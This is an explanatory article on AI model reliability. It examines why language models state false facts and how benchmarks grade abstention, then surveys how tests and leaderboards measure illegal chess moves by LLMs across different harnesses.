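To find out why, Nguyen and colleagues turned parts of each model up and down and measured the effect on this difference. About 5% of the parts mattered in a typical model. Parts in the earlier layers pushed towards an answer, and parts in the later layers pushed against one, often too weakly to reverse the result. Amplifying the later parts, even to a thousand times their normal strength, left the models answering unanswerable questions about as often as before. A small separate network used the activity of these parts to decide whether the model should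 answer. It made the right decision 12.2 percentage points more often than the models' own scores did, and it wrongly declined answerable questions less often.

The finding supports the view that a model fails to decline partly because it doesn't use information it already has. But the study tested questions that nobody can answer, or that a supplied text doesn't answer. An official's birthday is different because an answer exists and the model lacks it. The study also doesn't show that grading caused the imbalance between the early and late parts.

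### Errors about well-documented people

Google's summary called Harry Shearer British even though thousands of pages cover him, so rarity can't explain the error. When every fact in question appears many times in the training data, the singleton rate (the share of facts that appear only once) is zero and the bound is uninformative. The bound sets a minimum only for errors that come from rare facts, and doesn't limit how many other errors a model makes.

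Kalai and colleagues raise a similar problem themselves. Authors publicise their work, so the title of a book or article usually appears on several websites, in a CV and in other people's references. The singleton rate should therefore be low, yet invented references have been one of the most prominent kinds of hallucination. They answer that the model may represent such facts poorly, and that a neural network is less reliable than a database of titles.

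"Why Language Models Hallucinate" illustrates poor representation with an old type of model that predicts each word from the previous two. Given "She lost it and was completely out of" and "He lost it and was completely out of", the model can't tell whether "her mind" or "his mind" should follow, because both end in the same two words. It will be wrong at least half the time however much text it learns from. Modern models process the whole sentence. The example shows that a model's design can cause errors that more data won't fix, but it doesn't identify the flaw that produces a false reference or a wrong birthplace.

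Some errors about famous people occur because the particular fact is rare in the training text, even though the person is mentioned often. An actor's best-known film may be named on thousands of pages and his first school on only one. Other errors come from false statements in the training text, though the theorem assumes there are none. Neither explanation works well for Shearer's birthplace, which is a basic, widely published fact.

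Marcus explains that error differently. He thinks these systems have no stable record of each person to consult and update, so they mix up the details of similar people. A database with an entry for Shearer would return Los Angeles every time. His explanation covers exactly the cases that rarity does not explain. Kalai and colleagues come close to it in their comparison with a database of titles, and their example of a system that never invents anything is also a database.

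*Somewhat Contra Marcus on AI Scaling*, a blog post written in response to Marcus's wider argument, argues that people don't have neat models of the world either, only messy habits of thought that approximate one when they work well. That is a reason not to infer too much from a single silly mistake, but it doesn't explain why a model gets a much-repeated fact wrong.

The features that Ferrando and colleagues found are a better reason to qualify Marcus's view. A model with an internal signal for whether it can recall facts about a person has at least some organised information about what it has learned. But that signal only marks the name as familiar, and the study doesn't show that the model also has a stable record of the person's life. Even stable records wouldn't prevent every invented fact, because most people have no entry in any database, and a model with no record of someone still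 has to respond that it has no information instead of guessing.

### Whether different grading would change behaviour

The 2026 paper tests part of the proposal on Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. Kalai and colleagues gave each model the 4,326 questions of SimpleQA and tried a simple consistency check. The model answers each question twice, then judges whether the two answers agree. It submits the first answer if they do and declines to answer otherwise.

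| Model | Accuracy | Accuracy with check | Score with stated penalty of 1 | The same with check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 | 0.61 | 0.46 | 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 | 0.42 | 0.18 | 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 | 0.36 | 0.22 | 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 | 0.34 | 0.14 | 0.17 |

The published scores imply that the check reduced GPT-5's wrong answers from about 44% to 14% of the questions. But GPT-5's accuracy also fell from 49% to 42%, so a developer who cared only about accuracy would reject the check. When the question specified a one-point penalty for an error, the check improved all four models' scores.

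Stating the penalty also affected the models' scores without the check. When each error lost a point but the question didn't mention this, GPT-5 scored 0.05 and Grok 4 scored 0.02. When the question mentioned it, they scored 0.18 and 0.22. The models can therefore adjust to a stated penalty, but not nearly enough. At penalties of 3 and 9 points, all four scored below zero without the check and would have done better by declining every question.

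This experiment doesn't settle whether new grading would produce better models, because the researchers didn't retrain any. It shows how the scores would reward a cautious model, but not whether developers would build one in response. The models might also learn to be careful only when a question mentions a penalty. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that users rarely state a confidence threshold, and someone who asks for a biography of a local official won't state one.

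Evidence also suggests that developers can reduce guessing before the leaderboards change, although right-or-wrong grading still looks like a real obstacle to better abstention. GPT-5-mini left 63% of the plain SimpleQA questions unanswered, which somewhat lowered its accuracy. Ferrando and colleagues quote Google's report that training examples encouraging refusals improved Gemma 2's factuality results. Some developers have also started to count errors in their own reports. Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4.6, for example, uses a net score that subtracts a point for each wrong answer.

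Web search reduces the number of facts a model lacks, but when a search finds nothing, a test that gives no credit for "I don't know" still rewards guessing. A consistency check misses any error that the model repeats every time.

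## What counts as an illegal move

FIDE's Laws of Chess do not rank illegal moves by severity, but when a language model makes one, it helps to know which rule the move breaks. A diagonal rook move is illegal in any position, while another move may be illegal only because of a queen at the far end of the board.

### Layers of legality

Software can check a model's reply in layers, starting with whether it names a move at all. An invented position, with White to move, can illustrate all of them:

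`r3k2r/pppnqpp1/4P3/6Pp/8/8/PPP2P1P/R2QK2R w Qkq - 1 18`

White's king is on e1, its queen is on d1, and its rooks are in the corners. White also has a pawn on e6. Black's queen on e7 and king on e8 are directly in front of the pawn, and a black knight on d7 is diagonally ahead of it. The squares from e2 to e5 are empty.

The last layer involves en passant, a special pawn capture. When a pawn advances two squares and lands beside an enemy pawn, the enemy pawn may capture it as if it had advanced one square, but only on the next move. Here White has a pawn on g5 and Black has one on h5.

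| Layer | White's reply | Why it fails | What the check requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unreadable reply | "I take the knight" | It doesn't say which piece takes | The notation |
| Missing piece | Bg2 | White has no bishop | White's pieces |
| Impossible movement | Rg2 | The rook on h1 would have to move diagonally | The rules and two squares |
| Blocked path | Rh4 | White's own pawn on h2 is in the way | The squares in between |
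| King left in check | exd7+ | Black's queen would attack White's king | The whole position |
| Castling | O-O | The rook on h1 has moved before | The position and earlier moves |
| En passant | gxh6 | Black's last move was not the pawn's advance to h5 | The position and the last move |

When a reply names a piece and two squares, the rules alone can show that the move is illegal only if the piece can never move that way. A rook, for example, cannot go from h1 to g2, wherever the other pieces are. Pawns are an exception because they may move diagonally only to capture, so whether a diagonal pawn move is legal depends on the position. All other kinds of illegal move also depend on the exact position, so a player who knows the rules perfectly can still break them after losing track of where a piece is.

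The last two rows require the FEN, because a diagram of the board doesn't show what happened earlier. The "Qkq" in the FEN lacks a capital K, so White can no longer castle on the king's side, and the dash after it means that en passant isn't possible.

Standard notation can make it hard to tell whether a model got the rules or the position wrong. If the rook is on h1 and the model plays "Rg2", it may have moved the rook diagonally, or it may have wrongly placed the rook on g1, where this would be a normal rook move. A test that asks for both the starting and ending squares can distinguish the two mistakes, since the reply would be "h1g2" in the first case and "g1g2" in the second.

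### The pinned pawn

Marcus's June 2025 essay shows a position in which o3, playing White, tried exd7+. The pawn would have captured a knight and given check, but the move was illegal because Black's queen had pinned the pawn to White's king. The invented position contains the same error, and the move passes most of the legality tests.

The reply is readable notation for a pawn on the e-file capturing on d7 with check. White has a pawn on e6, and Black's knight on d7 is diagonally in front of it, where pawns capture. The pawn moves only one square, so nothing can block it. The plus sign is also correct, because a pawn on d7 would attack Black's king on e8.

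The move is illegal because it takes the pawn off e6, leaving nothing between Black's queen on e7 and White's king on e1. The Laws make no exception for a move that also gives check. Capturing on f7 would expose the king in the same way, and the queen on e7 blocks the pawn from advancing, so the pawn has no legal move.

White's queen can still take the knight. Under the Laws, a pinned piece still attacks squares it can't move to, so after Qxd7+ Black's king may not capture the white queen. If Black's queen captures it, the pin disappears and the pawn can take on d7. White wins a knight for a pawn in the exchange. The illegal move and this strong legal one capture the same knight, and their notation differs by one character.

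### Bad moves and badly written moves

A legal move can be terrible. In the same position, White may play Qd6, although Black's pawn on c7 can then take the queen for nothing. Illegal moves and bad moves need separate measures. Kuo, Hsueh and Tsai (2023) examined both the legality and the quality of ChatGPT's moves in *Large Language Models on the Chessboard*.

Luke McShane's Spectator column *LLM chess* (2025) gives the moves of a game that o3 won against Grok 4 in the final of an August 2025 exhibition tournament. On move 12 o3 moved a bishop to g2 and lost its queen for a bishop. Four moves later Grok 4 made a capture that lost its queen. Both moves were legal, so a count of illegal moves would exclude two of the worst mistakes in the game.

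Tadepalli, a user of the forum LessWrong, reports a few games of his own. OpenAI's o4-mini-high allowed checkmate within six moves, and o3 after 16. GPT-4o, an older chat model, played 24 "pretty good moves" before it began to invent positions for the pieces. These are single games, but they show that a model can lose quickly without breaking a rule, or play reasonably until it loses track of the board.

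A reply can also name a legal move in a form that the test doesn't accept. A chess test by Epoch AI requires the starting and ending squares as four characters, such as b1c3. "Nc3" might mean the same move, but it breaks the format. Only an exact match with the best move counts as correct, so an illegal move, a misformatted one and a decent second choice all count as wrong. A score on such a test therefore doesn't measure how often a model makes illegal moves.

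### Acher's games of 2023

In September 2023, Slatton (2023) reported that a new OpenAI model, gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, played at about 1800 Elo and "never attempted illegal moves". Acher (2023) tested such claims in *Debunking the Chessboard*, using several hundred games by four OpenAI models, mostly against the chess program Stockfish at reduced strength.

Acher gave gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, which continues text and isn't tuned for chat, the heading of a grandmaster game followed by the move list so far. The model had to supply the next move in five or six tokens, which left no room to write out its reasoning. Acher counted a game as illegal the first time the model produced anything other than a legal move, and didn't let it try again.

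By this measure, 70 of its 439 games against Stockfish from the normal starting position (16%) were illegal. In 53 of the 70, the model wrote all or the beginning of "1-0", the notation for a win by White, instead of a move. Nearly all of these cases occurred when it was playing Black, usually in a lost position, so Acher considered whether it was resigning. The prompt may have contributed, because its heading already gave the result of the game as 1-0.

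Another five outputs began a written comment, and six were unfinished promotions. A pawn that reaches the far end of the board must become another piece, and "gxh8=" leaves out the new piece.

That leaves six games, or 1.4%, with an actual illegal move. The model made 23,066 moves across all the games, so roughly one move in 3,800 was illegal. Slatton may well have seen none in a smaller number of games.

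Acher examined eight illegal moves by hand, apparently these six and two more from games that began with random moves. Three moved a pinned piece, three jumped over a piece, and in one a pawn captured a pawn of its own side. In the eighth, after 174 moves, the model named a square that the piece couldn't reach. So seven of the eight were illegal because of where other pieces stood.

GPT-4, which Acher tested as a chat model, did much worse, producing an illegal output in 30 of 94 games (32%) against Stockfish. One of these was the word "Checkmate!", but nearly all the rest were moves that the position didn't allow. Counting only actual illegal moves, GPT-4 failed in about 30% of games and gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct in 1.4%, a much wider gap than the twofold difference in the headline figures. Treating promotions alike would not have narrowed this gap, because Acher completed GPT-4's automatically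 and left the other model's as they were.

The chat model gpt-3.5-turbo failed in 28 of 30 games against Stockfish, and the older text-davinci-003 failed in 72 of 73 games against all opponents. Acher suspected that training for chat had made GPT-4 worse at chess, but he noted that the prompts differed and that nobody outside OpenAI knew what chess data each model was trained on.

Many people know the problem from videos, notably those on GothamChess, the YouTube channel of the chess master Levy Rozman. *Chess as a case study in hidden capabilities in ChatGPT* describes such videos as showing ChatGPT making illegal moves for comic effect. The post reports that with a better prompt, ChatGPT played at around 1000 Elo and its first 20 to 30 moves were consistently legal. Entertaining games are a poor sample, but the post's results are consistent with them, because play still tended to deteriorate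 later.

More information in the prompt doesn't always help. In an exchange published with *Could illegal moves be explicitly prohibited in the prompt*, a user had GPT-3.5 keep its own FEN, a text code for the board position, during a game. The model struggled from the start to keep the FEN correct, and it made its first illegal move on move 7. Reliable software would have given it the correct position, but a FEN it wrote itself could add new errors.

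### Games from 2025

By June 2025, Acher had played automated games with o3 and o4-mini and found that both made illegal moves. Acher wrote, in a passage Marcus quotes, that one could force an illegal move "quite quickly", and that he had done so with o3 after 4 moves and after 6. Marcus treats this as a sign that little had improved since 2023.

Two months later OpenAI released GPT-5. Acher reports in *GPT-5 and GPT-5 Thinking as Other LLMs in Chess* that a simple four-move sequence got both the chat and the reasoning version to make an illegal move, as similar attempts had with o3, o4-mini and DeepSeek-R1. Marcus cited the result in *GPT-5 overdue, overhyped and underwhelming* as confirmation that GPT-5 still struggled with the rules.

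Acher was looking for a sequence that would make the models fail, and he calls his GPT-5 case "a very specific example". One such failure is enough to refute a claim that a model always plays legally, but it doesn't show how often the model fails in ordinary games or whether GPT-5 was better or worse than o3. These results may not apply to the several newer models OpenAI has since released.

Marcus compares a queen's jump over a knight with the Shearer error. The jump comes from a ChatGPT game that Jonty Westphal, a reader of his newsletter, sent him. When Marcus asked ChatGPT whether a queen can jump over a knight, it correctly answered no. Marcus doesn't say in his essay which model played the game or what prompt Westphal used.

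Someone could answer Marcus's question from a rulebook, and the question mentioned the knight. In the game, ChatGPT had to notice without help that a knight stood in the queen's path. A model or a beginner could therefore answer the question correctly and still make an illegal move in the game.

The most widely reported game of 2025 is weaker evidence about legality. In June, Robert Caruso, an engineer at the software company Citrix, had ChatGPT play Video Chess, a 1979 Atari 2600 game, on an emulator. Hong, in *An Atari game from 1979 “wrecked” ChatGPT in chess*, reports that ChatGPT lost, and includes an account that ChatGPT wrote after Hong sent it a link to a news story. In that account, ChatGPT repeatedly lost track of the board, confused rooks with bishops and conceded after about 90 minutes. Neither Hong nor the account mentions an illegal move or says which model played.

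*Playing chess with GPT* responds to the Atari story with a working program that gives the model the current position on every turn. Its developer argues that nobody should expect a language model to remember the board over many turns, but that an advanced one will suggest legal and fairly competent moves if given the position. This objection only partly applies to Caruso's match because, according to ChatGPT, he reset the board and clarified the pictures during play without solving the problem.

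### Illegal moves by people

Marcus writes that no experienced human player would ever try to jump a queen over a knight. *Frontier LLMs Fail to Maintain an Internal Model* (jonathan, July 2026), a post with a summary written by Claude, also contrasts current models' illegal moves with the play of competent people.

People do make illegal moves, and tournament rules provide for them. In a standard game under FIDE's rules, an illegal move is complete once the player has pressed the clock. The arbiter then restores the earlier position and gives the opponent two extra minutes. A player who makes a second illegal move loses the game, or draws if the opponent could not possibly give checkmate. ChessBase's *Illegal moves and irregularities* points out that these penalties apply to other breaches of the Laws only where the Laws specify this.

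In rapid chess (less than an hour per player) and blitz (at most ten minutes per player), the opponent gets one extra minute after an illegal move. Until the end of 2017, a single illegal move lost the game at once if the arbiter intervened or the opponent stopped the clock, according to *New FIDE Laws of Chess for Blitz, Rapid Still Not Perfect*. FIDE changed this rule to bring fast games into line with standard ones.

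Acher's experiment was stricter than either version of today's rules, because one illegal output decided the game. A person who tried exd7+ in the invented position would get another chance. The Laws require players to move or capture a piece they have deliberately touched, if they legally can. The pinned pawn can't move, but White's queen can take the knight, so the player would have to make that capture, which is the strong move.

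FIDE also penalises some physical errors as illegal moves, such as using two hands to castle or pressing the clock without having moved. A language model can't make these mistakes, but it can leave a promotion unfinished, as in "gxh8=", which doesn't name the new piece. If a player leaves a pawn on the last rank and presses the clock, the move is illegal, but the arbiter replaces the pawn with a queen and the game goes on. Under FIDE's rules, an arbiter would thus penalise "gxh8=" and repair it, whereas Acher wondered whether a repair would still be a fair test of the model.

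Even grandmasters sometimes leave their kings in check. At the World Blitz Championship in December 2017, Ernesto Inarkiev was in check from Magnus Carlsen, then the world champion, and replied by giving check himself. Like o3's exd7+, his move attacked the enemy king but left his own exposed. Carlsen moved his king instead of immediately objecting. Both players had only seconds to think, while o3 was not under that time pressure.

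Under the rules for fast games, when a game does not have its own arbiter, an illegal move stands if neither an arbiter nor the opponent objects before the next move.

The rate at which people make illegal moves is much harder to establish. Chess websites don't let players enter them, so the millions of games played there contain none. In tournaments, the players return to the position before the illegal move and continue, and the published record normally shows only the replacement move. A database of human games will therefore contain almost no illegal moves, however many the players attempted.

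Competent players sometimes make illegal moves. Still, it is plausible that an experienced player who can see the board and has time to think will very rarely jump a queen over a knight, and hardly ever in the first six moves. No published count confirms this, but the two-strike rule would be unworkable if strong players made illegal moves in a large share of their games, as GPT-4 did in 2023.

The comparison is also uneven because people normally see the board. *Chess as a case study in hidden capabilities in ChatGPT* notes that a model given only the moves is in effect playing blindfold. FIDE's rules allow blind and visually disabled players to follow the game by touch on a separate board. If the two boards no longer match, the players go back through their written records to the last point of agreement. A fairer test would give experienced players the same move list as the model, with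 no board, and count the first move they name.

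## How legal play is tested and what the tests found

Tests have found very different rates of illegal moves by language models, partly because they use different harnesses. The harness, which is the software around the model in a test, determines whether the model gets a move list, a FEN or a drawn board, whether it can look up the legal moves, how many times it may try again after a mistake, and whether it forfeits the game when its tries run out. Researchers also count differently, with some reporting the share of moves that were illegal and others the share of games with at least one illegal move.

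### GPT-4 in four harnesses

Tests of GPT-4, a chat model OpenAI released in 2023, show how much these choices matter. Acher's games gave it the moves played so far, and it lost at its first illegal output. *How well can LLMs solve chess puzzles?* (2024), a test by the search company Kagi, gave it the FEN of a single position. *LLM CHESS* let it look up the board and the legal moves. *LLMs ranked by Lichess Classical rating*, a public leaderboard without a named author, gives models the FEN, a drawn board and the moves played so far on every turn, but no list of legal moves.

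| Test | After an illegal move | GPT-4's result |
|---|---|---|
| Acher, 2023 | The game ends | 32% of 94 games ended in an illegal output |
| Kagi | The answer counts as wrong | 18.3% of 1,000 answers were illegal |
| *LLM CHESS* | Up to three attempts | None of 33 games ended through an instruction error |
| *LLMs ranked by Lichess Classical rating* | One more try, then forfeit | 13.1% of first attempts were illegal, over 204 games |

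OpenAI updated GPT-4 several times, so the four tests may not have used the same version, but most of the difference in results probably comes from the harnesses. GPT-4 could ask for the legal moves in *LLM CHESS*, where it appeared reliable, but not in Acher's games, where it appeared unable to play properly. Finishing a game is also a low standard. In *LLM CHESS*, GPT-4 never beat an opponent that moved at random. It drew 30 games by reaching the move limit and lost the other three by checkmate.

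Retries can hide many illegal moves. If each attempt has a 90% chance of being legal, regardless of earlier attempts, a model will fail twice in a row on one move in 100 and four times in a row on one in 10,000. Repeated failures are probably more common than this, because a position that causes one mistake is likely to cause another.

The exhibition tournament that o3 won on the competition platform Kaggle in August 2025 allowed retries. *Deep Research Report*, a machine-written page and so a weak source, gives the limit as four attempts per move. McShane's *LLM chess* column reports that most games ended in checkmate rather than disqualification for illegal moves, but because of the retries, the models may still have made a fair number of illegal first attempts. Kaggle has since run a permanent ranking called Game Arena. *ChessQA* (Wen, Tang and Anderson, 2025), in its survey of chess tests,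 lists Game Arena's main measure as the outcome of the game, which doesn't separate a loss by illegal move from a loss by checkmate.

### Single positions

In March 2024, Kagi asked each model for the best move in the same 1,000 positions from the puzzle database of the chess site Lichess. It added GPT-4o in May. GPT-4o had the lowest rate of illegal answers, 12.7%. The rate was 46.4% for Claude 3 Opus, 68.3% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and 83.2% for Mixtral 8x7B, an open model. Gemini 1.5 Pro has no score because Kagi couldn't get it to reply with the move alone. All these models are now more than two years old.

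Illegal answers explain only part of the difference in puzzle-solving between GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus. Of the puzzles to which each model gave a legal answer, GPT-4o solved 57% (501 puzzles) and Claude 3 Opus solved 13% (72 puzzles).

In Kagi's sample prompt, the instruction is to find White's best move, but the FEN has Black to move, and Black's king is in check. If other prompts had the same contradiction, some of the illegal answers may have been moves for the wrong side. GPT-4o still solved half the puzzles, so the fault didn't make the task impossible.

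Puzzles may also be harder to play legally than ordinary games. Claude 3 Opus gave a legal answer to 54% of Kagi's puzzles, but 85% of its first attempts were legal in 193 full games on the public leaderboard. Those games include openings, where a familiar move is usually legal, and the leaderboard gives models more information than a bare FEN.

Epoch AI's *Chess Puzzles* (2025) has 100 positions that appear in no other source. Epoch generated games that began with six random moves by each side and continued with Stockfish playing at randomly chosen strengths. It then used Stockfish at full strength to find positions with a single best move that the player had missed. It removed those where that move was an obvious capture. A model gets the FEN and a budget of a million tokens. Only the best move counts as correct, so the score doesn't measure legality.

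When Epoch published the test in December 2025, the best frontier model scored below 40%. Five human players each tried 20 of the puzzles. Two, rated 2400 and 2035, solved 75%, and the other three, including one rated 2265, solved between 40% and 50%. Their recorded times ranged from two to seven minutes per puzzle. Their puzzles were slightly harder than the full set, since AI models scored an average of 5.4 percentage points lower on them. Even strong players therefore often fail to find the best move in these positions.

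On 14 October 2026 Epoch released a second version and stopped showing the old scores. In the first version, some models ran out of tokens before submitting an answer, and the test marked them wrong. Generality Labs, an auditing organisation, found that this happened often with several Claude configurations. The new harness prompts a model to continue if its reply breaks off, and to move immediately if it has used its whole token budget. It also compares the move directly with the answer key, whereas the old harness used a language model to extract the answer. Epoch describes the scores in the two versions as broadly similar, so these faults didn't affect the overall results much, although they could matter for a particular model.

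### Games against a random player

*LLM CHESS* mainly tests whether a model can finish a game. Each turn starts a new conversation that does not include the earlier moves. The model can request a diagram of the board or a list of legal moves before it plays with the command `make_move`. It loses the game if it gives three invalid replies at one step of the conversation, or if it uses ten steps without moving. The game is a draw after 100 moves by each side.

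The opponent picks its moves at random from the legal ones. The researchers chose such a weak player so that the result would depend mostly on following instructions. Each model played 30 games as Black, and its score was:

`Win/Loss = 50% + 50% × (wins − losses) / games`

A model scores 50% if it draws every game or if it wins half and loses half. Only reasoning models scored above 50%. OpenAI's o3 won all 30 games at medium reasoning effort and 27 at low effort.

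The paper reports that, among the 44 models with a score above zero, models without reasoning lost an average of 71.9% of their games through instruction errors, and reasoning models lost 24.4%. But its table of individual results for those 44 models gives averages of about 41% and 9%. The published averages match the results if they also include another 35 models, which lost every game through instruction errors. Reasoning models did much better by either set of averages. But the 71.9% figure is misleading for chat models that could play at all, since GPT-4, GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4.5 lost no games this way.

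Instruction errors include more than illegal moves. Claude 3 Haiku lost 27 of its 30 games by using up the ten steps, which typically means the model kept asking for the board or the legal moves without playing one. Other models wrote long comments, and the software couldn't find a command in them. In an analysis of 76 models, the researchers counted about 123 unusable replies and 75 illegal moves per 1,000 moves, so illegal moves were 38% of the mistakes. Seventy-five per 1,000 is still a high rate for models that could request a list of every legal move, and the researchers report that some chose an illegal move even after receiving the list.

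DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model from January 2025, lost 60% of its games through instruction errors. The researchers then combined it with OpenAI's GPT-4.1 models. R1 and two copies of GPT-4.1 mini each proposed a reply, and another GPT-4.1 model turned the proposals into a final one. With this combination, every game ended normally, and the score rose from 32.3% to 62.9%. GPT-4.1 scored 43.8% alone and GPT-4.1 mini 30.4%, so R1's proposals probably helped. R1 seems to have played better chess than its score reflected, but had trouble giving its replies in the required format. The combination may also have removed some illegal moves, so formatting may not explain all of R1's losses.

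### Changing the tools and the board

The researchers also changed the harness while keeping the models and the random opponent the same. They tested xAI's Grok 3 Mini and OpenAI's o4-mini, both at low reasoning effort, in 30 games per setting.

| Setting | Grok 3 Mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Standard: drawn board and legal moves on request | 61.7% | 73.3% |
| Legal moves always in the prompt | 68.3% | 93.3% |
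| Board and legal moves in the prompt, `make_move` the only command | 71.7% | 96.7% |
| FEN in place of the drawn board | 63.3% | 95.0% |
| FEN, without access to the legal moves | 36.7% | 86.7% |
| Standard, with the earlier moves added | 75.0% | 76.7% |

Putting the same information in the prompt, so that the model didn't have to request it, raised o4-mini's score by 23 points. Raising its reasoning effort from low to medium in the standard setting increased the score by about 13 points in a larger set of games. Replacing the drawn board with a FEN also helped o4-mini greatly but made almost no difference to Grok 3 Mini, so how the two models compare depends on the harness.

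The run without legal moves should be compared with the FEN setting because, as the appendix explains, it also used a FEN to supply the castling rights that the drawn board doesn't show. In the FEN setting, o4-mini scored 95.0% and Grok 3 Mini 63.3%. Both models did worse without the list of legal moves. The fall was 8 points for o4-mini, equivalent to two or three wins becoming losses in 30 games, which could be chance. Grok 3 Mini fell by 27 points and evidently depended on the list much more. The main text of the paper instead compares the run with the standard setting and wrongly concludes that o4-mini improved, from 73.3% to 86.7%, when it could no longer look up the legal moves.

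Adding the earlier moves barely changed o4-mini's score, but the share of its moves that were blunders fell from 11.2% to 1.6%. A blunder is a move that reduces the player's estimated chance of winning by at least 30 percentage points. A score based on results against a random player may not reflect a change of this size because such an opponent seldom punishes blunders.

### A rating for o3

To compare the strongest models with people, the researchers had them play Dragon, a chess program with adjustable skill levels. Each level has an estimated rating on chess.com, a popular chess site. Elo theory predicts the average score of a player with rating R against an opponent with rating Q, counting a draw as half a point:

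`expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^((Q − R) / 400))`

An opponent with the same rating gives an expected score of 0.5, and one rated 400 points lower gives about 0.91. The researchers looked for the rating at which o3's expected total score equalled its actual total over all its games. They then added 35 points because the models always played Black, which is a slight disadvantage. At low reasoning effort, o3 had a rating of 758, compared with an average of 611 for chess.com users and −122 for the random player.

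A single rating describes o3's results poorly, however. Before the 35-point correction, its rating was about 723, which predicts a score of 94% against Dragon's lowest level, rated 250, and 46% against level 5, rated 750. It did worse than predicted against the lowest level, scoring 82%, and better than predicted against level 5, scoring 72%. Chance may explain part of these differences, since o3 played about 33 games per level, and the ratings of the lowest levels are estimates. At level 10, rated 1375, o3 scored only 3%.

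These results are from the first half of 2025. In September, Maxim Saplin, one of the developers of *LLM CHESS*, updated *Can LLMs Play Chess?*, an earlier post on his experiments, to say that GPT-5 could play reasonable chess and beat an average chess.com player. According to the project's website, *LLM Chess Leaderboard*, the 2025 reasoning models have mastered the instructions and improved at chess. The website also reports how much of a game models complete on average before an error interrupts it. Like the instruction errors in the paper, this measure counts illegal moves and invented commands together.

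### When the model already has the legal moves

In *ChessArena*, Liu, He and colleagues (2025) had 13 models play over 800 games. They gave nearly all the models the list of legal moves because most couldn't play effectively without it. Even with the list, several chose illegal moves more than 5% of the time, and replies in the wrong format were common. A model that failed to produce a legal move forfeited the game, and these forfeits were the main reason a few models did worse than a program that picks legal moves at random.

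If the prompt lists the legal moves, a model can play legally by copying one, without knowing any rules. An illegal move then means the model failed to follow instructions, and is poor evidence about whether it knows where the pieces are. Supplying the list is useful for comparing how well models choose between moves, but much less useful for testing whether they can work out which moves are legal.

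The models played in four modes. In three, the model received the current position, and the modes differed in whether it could, or had to, write out its reasoning before moving. Nearly all the models played badly when they weren't allowed to reason. In the fourth, called Blindfold, the model received only the earlier moves, as a long conversation, and had to work out the position from them. Four models, including o3 and GPT-4.1, still played competently in this mode, but most models did best when they had the position and could reason.

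None of the models beat Maia-1100, a chess program that imitates amateur players and has a rating of about 1600 on Lichess. Liu and colleagues presented the study at a major computational linguistics conference in July 2026, but the models in it date from 2025 or earlier, and newer models have done better.

Chess Arena, a separate project despite its name, is an open server where anyone can connect a model. It too supplies the legal moves on every turn. In early September 2026 it recorded 1.33 illegal attempts per 100 moves for Claude Opus 5, 2.78 for Claude Fable 5.1 and 22.73 for DeepSeek V4 Flash. But Opus 5 had played only two games and the others one each. Opus 5's rate matches one illegal attempt in 75 moves and Fable's matches one in 36, so the difference between them isn't meaningful. DeepSeek's rate would be about five in 22, which is harder to dismiss as a slip. The server rates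 each combination of model and harness separately, which is sensible because harnesses matter so much.

On *ChessBench*, another leaderboard, legal-move lists reportedly had a larger effect, raising the share of legal moves by "Claude Opus" from 8% to 73%. The figures appear in a summary of the leaderboard, *ChessBench* (2026), which Claude Sonnet 5 wrote in July 2026 in a conversation with jonathan, who published it. Claude Sonnet 5 treats the increase as proof that "Claude Opus" can't work out the legal moves itself.

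That conclusion is too strong, because 27% of the moves were illegal even with the list, and an inability to derive legal moves can't explain those. The summary gives neither the version of Opus nor its prompt. The starting figure of 8% is also hard to reconcile with the leaderboard in *LLMs ranked by Lichess Classical rating*, where every version of Claude Opus from 2024 to 2026 made a legal first attempt at least 85% of the time without a list. A fault in the harness or in the format of the replies could produce such a low figure, as it did for R1 in *LLM CHESS*.

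### Testing the parts of the task

In a game, a model has to read the position, find a legal move and report it correctly, so the result doesn't show where it went wrong. ChessQA tests such abilities separately. Its 3,500 questions include 1,100 on the rules and the board. In some of these, the model has to list the pieces, say whether a king is in check, or list the legal moves of one piece or of a whole side. In others, it receives a FEN followed by a sequence of moves and has to give the FEN of the resulting position. These sequences are 1 to 5, 6 to 10 or 11 to 15 plies long, so the scores can show whether accuracy falls as the length increases.

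Listing every legal move is harder than playing one. In a position with 30 legal moves, a model that finds 29 of them could still play only legal moves, but it would fail a question that requires the complete list. Wen and colleagues tested models available by October 2025 and found persistent weaknesses in all five of their categories, which range from basic rules to choosing the best written comment on a position.

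Liu and colleagues used an easier version of the listing task, in which they named a square and asked which piece stood there and what legal moves it had. Some were trick questions in which the square was empty or the piece belonged to the side not on move, so the right answer was that there were no legal moves. The reasoning models, including o3 and DeepSeek-R1, answered almost perfectly. R1 could therefore work out a piece's legal moves from a given position, so it seems even more likely that a problem with the commands caused its many losses in *LLM CHESS*.

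### Training a small model on chess

Liu and colleagues also trained Qwen3-8B, a small open model that ranked near the bottom in their games. They first trained it on conversations about chess rules and tactics, then on selected examples of reasoning from games in ChessArena. Finally, the model practised choosing moves, with Stockfish's evaluation of each move as the reward.

When given the legal moves, the trained model was the best of those that don't use extended reasoning. The result is therefore better evidence of its ability to choose good moves and reply in the right format than of its ability to avoid illegal moves. But the model also got better at naming pieces and listing their legal moves, which the researchers hadn't specifically trained it to do. Small models thus seem to be weak at chess partly because they lack suitable practice, which a modest amount of training can supply.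 The same training may not help a large model that already plays legally most of the time.

### Counting by move or by game

ChessBench measures legality with a score called coherence, which combines two ways of counting:

`coherence = share of moves that are legal × share of games with no illegal move`

Suppose a model makes 4,000 moves in 100 games, and 20 of the moves are illegal. Its share of legal moves is 99.5% however the illegal moves are distributed, but its coherence, the share of games with no illegal moves, can vary. If the 20 illegal moves fall in 20 different games, the model fails in one game out of five and coherence is 0.80. If they all fall in two games, it fails in one out of fifty and coherence is 0.98.

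According to Claude's summary, the highest coherence scores on the leaderboard in July 2026 were 0.915 for GPT-5.4, 0.890 for GPT-5.5, 0.810 for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, 0.764 for Claude Fable 5 and 0.716 for o3. Neither share can be larger than 1, so a coherence of 0.915 means that at most 8.5% of GPT-5.4's games contained an illegal move. For Claude Fable 5, the upper limit is 23.6%. These scores need checking against the leaderboard itself.

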